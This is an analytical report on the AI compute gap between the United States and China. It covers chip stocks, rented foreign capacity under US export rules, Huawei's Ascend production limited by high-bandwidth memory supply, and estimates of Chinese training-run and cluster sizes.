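On any of these counts the United States is far ahead. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the computing power is in the United States, seven times China's share. It also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than the highest estimate of China's total.

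### From the country to the company

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power five leading American developers used in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
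| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI used about as much as ChinaTalk counts on the whole Chinese mainland. Many Chinese companies share that stock, along with government users.

Much less is known about individual Chinese companies. Epoch AI groups all mainland buyers together, and the holdings of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are known mostly from individual deals. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's rental figure is the size of ByteDance's cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Google owns about a quarter of the world's stock, more than any other company, which suggests a rough ceiling for ByteDance's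 share of China's. A quarter of China's 2.8 million would give ByteDance 700,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than SpaceXAI has, but ByteDance would also need many of them for its video apps.

Spending figures are firmer for two smaller developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), because both had to disclose them before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, and Zhipu $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 14 times as much as the two combined. Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025 was more than ten times theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Zhipu's figure leaves out hardware it owns, but the company seems to rely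 mainly on rented computing.

For these two companies, the limit may be money rather than chips. A run of 1e27 FLOP on 330,000 H100s takes 792 million chip-hours. That would cost $1.2 to $2.4 billion at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for renting the similar H800. The two companies' combined budget was $357 million, so neither could have afforded such a run even without export controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are far richer, so a shortage of chips is a more plausible limit for them.

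### Whether rented chips can train a model

Zakaria cites latency, the delay in sending data between distant places, as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large-scale training. The chips in a run constantly exchange results, so splitting a run between Shenzhen and Johor would leave many of them idle. But latency matters much less between the chips and the engineers, so a developer can put the whole run at one foreign site, send the training data ahead and copy the finished model home. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) takes up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

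A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article argued that distance to overseas data centers was no barrier to training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger one. The reader seems to be right about distance, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. The data restrictions would hamper a company that wants to train on its users' conversations or videos, but would matter much less to one that relies on public web text. However, a training run at one site can use only the chips there, and China's million or so rented H100-equivalents are spread over many sites and customers.

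### What the November 2026 rule puts at risk

The American rule on remote access therefore threatens training as well as inference. BIS did not quantify the computing power involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Rented chips would make up 36% of China's total if ChinaTalk's estimate of them is right, and 27% if King's lower figure is.

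Not all of that is at risk, because the rule has gaps and exemptions and BIS may grant some licences. Neither estimate counts these cases separately. If a quarter of the rented computing power stays available, which is only a guess, 500,000 to 770,000 H100-equivalents are at risk. If half stays available, 335,000 to 510,000 are at risk.

The loss could also be gradual. BIS guidance from May 2026 on Chinese-owned companies abroad told bona fide data center operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS may be similarly lenient when the deadline for existing operators passes in February 2027. Much of the capacity planned in Southeast Asia is reserved for Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the rule may reduce their access to future chips more than to current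 ones. Nvidia has added to the pressure by telling operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

A developer that loses a foreign site would have to rely on chips already in mainland China. The Nvidia chips there that are best suited to training are H800s bought in 2023, smuggled chips, and some tens of thousands of H200s.

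## How many AI chips China can make

Nvidia has stopped shipping data center chips to China, and the American remote-access rule threatens China's access to rented ones, so growth in China's computing power depends increasingly on Chinese factories. An AI accelerator combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), using advanced packaging to join them. Output is limited by the scarcest of logic dies, HBM and packaging capacity, and since 2025 that has probably been HBM.

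### From wafer to accelerator

A factory prints logic dies layer by layer on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, then cuts the wafers apart. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, does most of this work in the country. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, prints its finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls have kept SMIC from getting EUV machines, so it uses older ones and exposes the finest layers several times. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the older machines can make chips of the 7-nanometre class, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and could probably make finer ones if someone is willing to pay for slow output and many faulty dies.

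Yield is the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman give SMIC's yield at 7 nanometres as below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yield is lowest for large dies, because each one covers more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a defect.

SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimated that a wafer takes about eight months to become a packaged Huawei Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). At that pace, most wafers that SMIC starts after April become finished chips the following year.

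High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks of several memory dies, and each accelerator needs several stacks. Three companies outside China, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM, and since December 2024 American rules have barred them from selling it to China. Packaging comes last, so a failure there wastes memory and logic dies that worked.

### The calculation

The number of finished chips is the smaller of two results:

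Chips from logic = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Chips from memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and finer to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. Huawei doesn't publish the size of its dies, but about 80 would fit on a wafer if each measured 650 square millimetres. If 10,000 wafers a month went to the 910C, SMIC would make 9.6 million dies a year from 120,000 wafers. At a 40% yield, 3.84 million of them would work, enough for 1.92 million chips.

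CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026 by the same forecast. That would limit output to 250,000 910Cs, or 190,000 H100-equivalents, and leave seven out of eight working logic dies without memory.

| Yield of logic dies | Chips the dies allow | Output with 2 million HBM stacks | Output with 6 million | Output with 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
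| 20% | 960,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 | 960,000 |
| 40% | 1.92 million | 250,000 | 750,000 | 1.92 million |
| 60% | 2.88 million | 250,000 | 750,000 | 2 million |

Tripling the die yield adds no chips until China has far more memory than CXMT could supply. Packaging losses, however, reduce output immediately. If a fifth of the packages fail, 250,000 chips become 200,000. Patel and colleagues assume lower yields in China than at foreign companies such as TSMC, for both dies and packaging.

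The 80 dies per wafer is an assumption, but it fits another claim by Patel and colleagues, that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies a year with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. Five percent of 45,000 wafers a month gives 1.1 million working dies a year at a 50% yield. The assumption doesn't fit their statement that 20,000 wafers a month would give millions of dies a month, since that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million.

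SMIC's capacity is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to expand 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. If that is right, the example uses half of SMIC's advanced capacity, and the rest is shared between Huawei's phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

### Dies and finished chips in 2025

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei produced in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

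Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up dies and finished chips. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. However, in the firm's September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2026.

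Huawei's shipments in 2025 are poor evidence of what SMIC can make, because the dies may have come from TSMC. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei before the export control violation came to light. The 805,000 Ascends shipped in 2025 contain about 1.5 million dies, since the older 910B has one die and the 910C has two. Huawei shipped another 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, with perhaps 500,000 to 760,000 dies. It could have built both years' Ascends entirely from TSMC dies, even if a quarter of those dies were faulty. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies in these chips. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by mid-2026.

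Huawei's revenue gives a rough check on the number of finished chips. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The 910C was priced at 90,000 yuan (about $13,400) before the increases of 2026, so that revenue would equal sales of about 560,000 chips. The number is lower if the revenue includes servers and networking. Even so, the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 looks too low, at least as a count of all the AI chips Huawei sold.

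### The Ascend line

In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), the Huawei executive Eric Xu described the company's chip plans through 2028. Huawei revised the plans in September 2026, and the table gives the current version. Speeds are for 8-bit numbers, except for the first two chips, which have no native 8-bit format for training and are listed at their 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Launch | Peak speed (petaFLOP per second) | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
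|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | 2025 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | 4 | 2.0 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

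The figures for the 980 are preliminary and come from DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var*, a Turkish report on Huawei's 2026 conference.

Huawei sells each of the next two generations in two versions. PR chips are for recommendation systems and prefill, when a trained model reads the user's prompt. They have cheaper memory because both tasks need a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. DT chips are for training and decoding, when the model writes its answer, and need much faster memory. The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die.

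At an event in September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its 960DT chip forward from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first and admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The earlier launch lets Huawei sell better chips in 2027, but it doesn't increase the supply of memory, and each 960DT has twice as much memory as a 950DT.

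The 950 chips are about a third slower than the 910C by total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use. McGuire thinks this may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. But the 950 may be slower because it has one logic die where the 910C has two, which Huawei's description suggests but doesn't state. In that case, each die is about a third faster. The 950 is also faster than the 910C for training on 8-bit numbers.

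Huawei says it will double its chips' computing power with each yearly release. Measured from the 910C instead of the slower 950, however, its plan would double processing performance about every two years between 2025 and 2028. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled every 1.43 years. Even if Huawei keeps to its schedule, its individual chips will fall further behind Nvidia's unless Nvidia's progress slows.

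### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to the May report by Tom's Hardware. That target is higher than any estimate of its 910C output in 2025, but it is equivalent to only about 380,000 H100s.

Huawei also sold 910Cs in 2026. It expected $12 billion of revenue from AI processors that year, and 750,000 950PRs would bring in roughly $7 billion to $9 billion of that at 2026 prices. If the rest came from 910Cs, Huawei sold perhaps 200,000 to 400,000 of them. That would put its 2026 total at 530,000 to 680,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 550,000 for the 2025 chips that Patel and colleagues counted. Huawei may therefore have sold many more chips in 2026 than in 2025 but added little more computing power.

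Huawei's statements about deployment are hard to turn into a chip count. In September it announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs (large groups of linked chips) built on the Ascend 950, as 董 reported in *华为全联接大会*. The system Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips. A thousand of those would contain over a million chips, more than the target for the whole year, so many of the deployed systems must be smaller.

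Patel and colleagues had forecast that production would fall in 2026 to the equivalent of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, once the foreign memory ran out. Unless Huawei fell far short of its target, it found more memory than they expected.

### The memory shortage

China acquired most of its HBM stockpile before the American controls took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Companies later shipped some more to China inside non-functional chips, which were sent for their memory.

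Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, but by their own figures it could have lasted longer. Assuming four stacks for each 910B, the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 used 8 to 9 million stacks, which leaves 4 to 5 million for other Chinese chipmakers and for later years. If 4 million had been left for 2026, they and CXMT's 2 million would have been enough for 750,000 910Cs, as in the middle column of the earlier table.

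By September 2026 the shortage was visible in chip prices. Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, puts the increase at 60%. TechCentral.ie, also relaying Reuters, reports that prices of older chips rose during the year too, from 60,000 to more than 80,000 yuan for the 950PR and from 90,000 to more than 110,000 for the 910C. It attributes the increases to Chinese companies having to buy HBM on the grey market at far above the normal price.

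The price gap between Huawei's two 950 chips is the best evidence of what memory costs. The chips share a logic die and differ mainly in the 950DT's faster memory, yet the 950DT costs about three times as much as the 950PR. Huawei may also be charging more because its customers have few other chips to train on. A 950DT costs $37,255 and provides half an H100-equivalent, so buyers pay about $74,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the price of an H100 outside China.

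Chinese negotiators also treated memory as the main shortage. In trade talks with the United States, they asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but not for more access to TSMC or lithography machines, Patel and colleagues report.

Huawei now designs its own HBM, and the 950 chips are the first to use it, but the source of this memory is unclear. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware described it as a joint effort with CXMT. In November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Huawei doesn't disclose the manufacturer and that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Either account is hard to reconcile with 750,000 950PRs unless much of their memory came from stockpiles, the grey market or an undisclosed factory. The first 950PR card went on sale with 112 gigabytes of memory, although Huawei had promised 128 in its roadmap.

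CXMT has sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the type of memory in the H100. It has also sent samples of the faster HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E stacks work, against about 70% at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. High yields are difficult because one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers succeeds 95% of the time, about a third of the stacks fail.

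Huawei is trying a different way of stacking memory. According to iXBT's *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), the programme of a February 2027 chip conference describes a Huawei memory made of five whole wafers bonded together and joined to a controller die. The memory exchanges data over a connection 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of the newest industry standard. A maker who stacks separate dies can test them first and throw out the bad ones, but bonding whole wafers seals bad dies in with good ones, so Huawei may have to accept low yields to get the higher speed.

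A new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, worth at least 17.1 billion yuan, should open around the end of 2026 with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. Tom's Hardware doesn't say what a unit is. If it is a finished stack, a year's output would be enough for only 45,000 910Cs. If it is a wafer, which holds several hundred memory dies, a year's output could be enough for many times more.

### Cambricon and the other makers

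Cambricon, a Beijing company and Huawei's best-known domestic competitor, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. Its Siyuan 590 has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, so that many would equal roughly 76,000 H100s. The memory shortage raised the price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20 to 30% in two months. Smaller makers such as MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by similar amounts. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 units in 2026, partly by giving up chips it had meant for its own use.

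Chinese companies are taking over their home market for AI chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. But when Nvidia hardware is scarce, Chinese suppliers' share can rise without Chinese factories making many more chips. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's Eric Xu told reporters that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but that it lacks the capacity to meet demand there.

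### Compared with Nvidia

One estimate puts Huawei's output, measured in computing power, at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2.2% in 2027. These figures appear to come from McGuire, who rounds them to 5% and 2% in the text. They assume what McGuire calls a very aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. McGuire's median case assumes half as many chips each year, which halves the percentages.

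McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025, 80% of them Blackwells. If all the Blackwells were B200s, Nvidia's output would equal about 9.1 million H100s, and 800,000 910Cs would equal 6.7% of that. McGuire's percentage is lower, probably because some Blackwells are faster than the B200.

The aggressive case is realistic for 2025. McGuire describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already published an estimate of 805,000. With their mix of chips, Huawei's output would be just under 5% of Nvidia's. For 2026, the median case is more realistic. Its million chips are equivalent to about 630,000 H100s, which is within the range implied by Huawei's revenue and about 2% of Nvidia's output.

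Huawei's share of world output is smaller still. McGuire estimates that Google's own chips provided 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, so even in the aggressive case, Huawei made less than 4% of the three companies' combined total.

The early 960DT improves Huawei's outlook for 2027 somewhat. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year. If half of the 4 million chips in the aggressive case were 960s instead, Huawei's computing power would rise by half, and its share would rise from 2.2% to a little over 3%.

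### How much production could grow

Bernstein Research projects that Chinese suppliers will cover 55% of the domestic AI chip market by 2027 and that production capacity will exceed demand by 2028, according to Forkast. Huawei couldn't fill all its orders in 2026, and whether capacity catches up depends partly on how much computing power Chinese companies want by 2028.

There is a strong case that China's output of logic dies will grow rapidly. SMIC reportedly aims to make 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, and half a million by 2030. Huawei is adding two factories that could together exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than all but three companies in the world, and that Chinese firms stockpile foreign machines whenever they expect new export controls.

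If SMIC made 100,000 wafers a month, used half of them for the 910C or a similar chip, and achieved a 50% yield, it would produce 24 million working dies a year. That is enough for 12 million 910Cs, or about 9 million H100-equivalents, which would match Nvidia's output in 2025.

Those chips would need 96 million HBM stacks, seven times as many as China had ever imported when Patel and colleagues counted them. CXMT has enough wafers to make a large share of those stacks. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and projects under way or in negotiation could double the total. It also has the money, with a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. Patel and colleagues thought China could produce tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its memory wafers once it had the right equipment.

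But CXMT earns its profits from ordinary memory, on which its gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026. Moving wafers to HBM would reduce those profits, and at current yields CXMT would have to discard most of the HBM stacks it made. Its stock market prospectus lists no HBM project. Beijing could still push the company to make HBM, and a state fund has already invested $2 billion in CXMT.

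The size of the sacrifice would depend on the yield. With eight memory dies per stack and about 500 per wafer, making 96 million stacks a year would take about 500,000 wafers a month at a 25% yield, far more than CXMT can process today. At SK hynix's 70% yield, it would take about 180,000.

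## How large Chinese training runs and clusters are

The largest Chinese training runs with published estimates used between 1e25 and 4e25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in 2025, at 4.6e26, more than ten times as much. Developers rarely disclose these totals, so outsiders estimate them from either the amount of training text or the chips used.

### Counting tokens and counting chips

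The token method needs only two numbers:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the token passes through. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, and working backwards to find how each one should change takes about twice as much arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of parameters (the experts), the active parameters are a small share of the total. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate because the formula ignores some of the model's other arithmetic.

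The chip method is the formula from the first section: chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good test because DeepSeek disclosed the inputs for both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The token method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3e24 FLOP.

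DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 54 days, or 2.664 million chip-hours, on pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from text. The H800's 16-bit peak is 9.89e14 FLOP per second, so the chips could have done 9.5e24 FLOP in that time. At 35% utilization, they did 3.3e24 FLOP.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek didn't publish its utilization and 35% is the value that makes the two methods agree. A fairer test uses a range chosen independently. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training on H800s, which gives 1.4e24 to 3.3e24 FLOP. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and for such models Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513e15 FLOP/s per GPU, which raises the range to between 2.2e24 and 5.1e24 FLOP. The token estimate falls well inside this higher range.

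Even the 8-bit peak is uncertain. The H800's score under the American export rules implies a peak of 1.98e15, about 30% more than Denain and Wu's figure, which may belong to a slower version of the card. V3's utilization is 35%, 23% or 17%, depending on which peak speed is used. Any estimate that uses one of these percentages also has to use the peak speed it was calculated from.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

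Including the work on longer inputs and the later fine-tuning, V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.576 million, which it described as the cost of the official training run only. The figure leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change one part of a design to see what it contributes.

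It is also far less than the price of the hardware. At $25,000 each, 2,048 chips cost about $51 million.

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek resembled these companies, the research and development computing behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This is a rough guide, because the shares cover all of a company's models over a year.

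### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the figure that Meituan gave for its LongCat-2.0 model, and arrived at 2.4e25 FLOP. The token formula actually gives 2.2e25 for 35 trillion tokens. The small difference hardly matters next to the uncertainty about the tokens:

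| Assumed tokens | Kimi K3's training compute |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion (about the same as DeepSeek-V3) | 9.4e24 FLOP |
| 20 trillion | 1.2e25 FLOP |
| 35 trillion | 2.2e25 FLOP |
| 50 trillion | 3.1e25 FLOP |
| 100 trillion | 6.2e25 FLOP |

By contrast, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, estimates in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that K3 was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months at 35% utilization. At the B200's 16-bit speed, 2,000 chips for 90 days or 3,000 for 60 days would perform 1.2e25 FLOP, which implies about 20 trillion tokens. At the 8-bit speed, the total doubles to 2.4e25 FLOP, which matches Cunningham's estimate.

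The lower figure seems closer to what the group meant. The group tested its arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, while DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. That result requires 16-bit speeds, because at the 8-bit peak 2,000 H800s would have finished in under a month. But the group's range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips, which includes both estimates.

DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026. According to Nvidia, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. If DeepSeek trained each on 35 trillion tokens, V4-Pro took 1.0e25 FLOP and V4-Flash took 2.7e24. Unemployment Labs' figure of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro implies 1.0e25 to 1.2e25 FLOP. On these figures, the compute used for DeepSeek's largest run roughly tripled in the 16 months after V3, growing a little more than twofold a year.

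### The largest known runs

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI (United States) | 4.6e26 | chips and training time |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 3.6e25 | benchmark scores |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5e25 | parameters and data |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1.2e25 to 2.4e25 | parameters, with tokens assumed |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu | 1.2e25 | parameters and data |
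| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1e25 | parameters and data |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.0e25 to 1.2e25 | parameters, with tokens assumed |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.0e25 | parameters and data |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 7.9e24 | Epoch AI treats it as known |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3e24 | parameters and data |

Apart from the DeepSeek, Kimi and LongCat rows, the figures are Epoch AI's and date from mid-2025. Since then, Alibaba has probably trained larger models than Qwen2.5, and American developers may well have trained larger ones than Grok-3.

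The GLM-4-Plus figure at the top of the Chinese list is probably too high. Epoch AI estimated it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute it knew. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimates for the three Chinese models it names in that test were all too high, by factors of 4.6, 1.9 and 1.1. If the GLM-4-Plus estimate is too high by as much as those three were on average, the true figure is about 1.7e25.

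Zhipu's accounts also suggest that GLM-4-Plus took less than 3.6e25 FLOP to train. Even under Denain and Wu's lowest-cost assumptions (35% utilization and $1.50 per GPU-hour), a run of that size on H800s would cost $43 million. They estimate that Zhipu spent about $27 million on final training runs in the year to June 2025. GLM-4-Plus slightly predates that period, but Zhipu was presumably not spending more then.

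That leaves Doubao-pro as the largest Chinese run with a reasonably firm figure, at about a twentieth of Grok-3. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit at Tsinghua University that American labs have 10 to 100 times the computing resources of Chinese ones. The gap between the two runs fits that estimate, though it covers total resources and not single runs.

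### Epoch AI's trend for China

Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. It fitted a growth line to each group, using 49 Chinese and 60 other language and multimodal models that were among the ten largest models of any kind in their group at the time, with data up to January 2025. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese developers would have needed two years to reach the level that others had already reached, which implies a gap of about eightfold.

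The growth rates depend somewhat on the method. Counting only the largest model at each point in time gives 3.1-fold growth in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. Fitting the Chinese trend line a different way gives 3.5-fold growth, which would shorten the two years to one and a half.

If both trends had continued to November 2026, the gap would have widened from eightfold to between 15- and 21-fold. But the newer Chinese models fall below even the Chinese trend. ByteDance trained Doubao-pro by mid-2025 at the latest. If training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year from that run, it would have reached at least 7e25 FLOP by July 2026, when Moonshot released K3. K3 would have needed about 115 trillion training tokens to reach that size, more than three times as many as Cunningham assumed.

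Several things could explain the shortfall. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, so the largest Chinese run may not be publicly known. Mixture-of-experts designs let developers enlarge a model without enlarging the run in proportion. Developers have also moved some of their computing to later stages of training, which the token formula doesn't count. A shortage of chips would produce the same pattern, so the shortfall alone can't show that chips limit these runs.

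### Cluster sizes

Most figures for Chinese clusters have little evidence behind them. They are company claims, press reports, or inferences from the models themselves.

Bloomberg reported in September 2026, in a story carried by the Straits Times, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. At the September price, the chips alone would cost about $6 billion. According to a leaked transcript that Cunningham examined, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company already had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he reportedly equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. ByteDance's largest reported site is in Malaysia, where the Wall Street Journal counted about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips being installed for its use, according to Unemployment Labs.

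| Company and site | Chips | H100-equivalents | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 82,000 | press report, installation under way |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | 80,000 | press report of a plan |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 | reported rental deal |
| Meituan, LongCat-2.0 run | more than 50,000 Chinese chips | about 19,000 if Ascend 910Bs | company claim |
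| DeepSeek, existing Huawei chips | about 16,000 | 8,000 to 12,000 | leaked transcript |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 run | 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells | 4,500 to 6,800 | inferred from the model |
| Ant Group, Ling-3.1-flash run | 1,100 to 1,650 Blackwells | 2,500 to 3,800 | inferred from the model |
| DeepSeek, V3 run | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 | company disclosure |
| MiniMax, M3 run | 500 to 600 Blackwells | 1,100 to 1,400 | inferred from the model |

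The two largest sites have about equal nominal computing power. Either could complete a training run of about 2.4e26 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization, which is ten times Cunningham's estimate for K3 and about half of Grok-3's total. Neither is likely to do so soon. Bloomberg describes the Inner Mongolia chips as a way for DeepSeek to operate its models, which is inference rather than training, and Huawei would first have to obtain memory for them. ByteDance can keep using its site only if the operator gets a licence under the remote-access rule of November 2026.

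Training K3 would have occupied 4,000 to 8,000 H100s for 100 days, less than 0.3% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. By the method in the first section, one company's largest run could use 11 to 26% of a country's computing power, so the publicly known runs are dozens of times smaller than China's total stock would allow.

Money is probably part of the reason. Moonshot's latest funding round raised $3.5 billion, according to Cunningham. Renting H100s at $2 an hour for a run of Grok-3's size would cost about $730 million, which Moonshot could pay. But if the final run used only a fifth of the computing needed to develop the model, the whole program would cost about $3.7 billion, more than the round raised.

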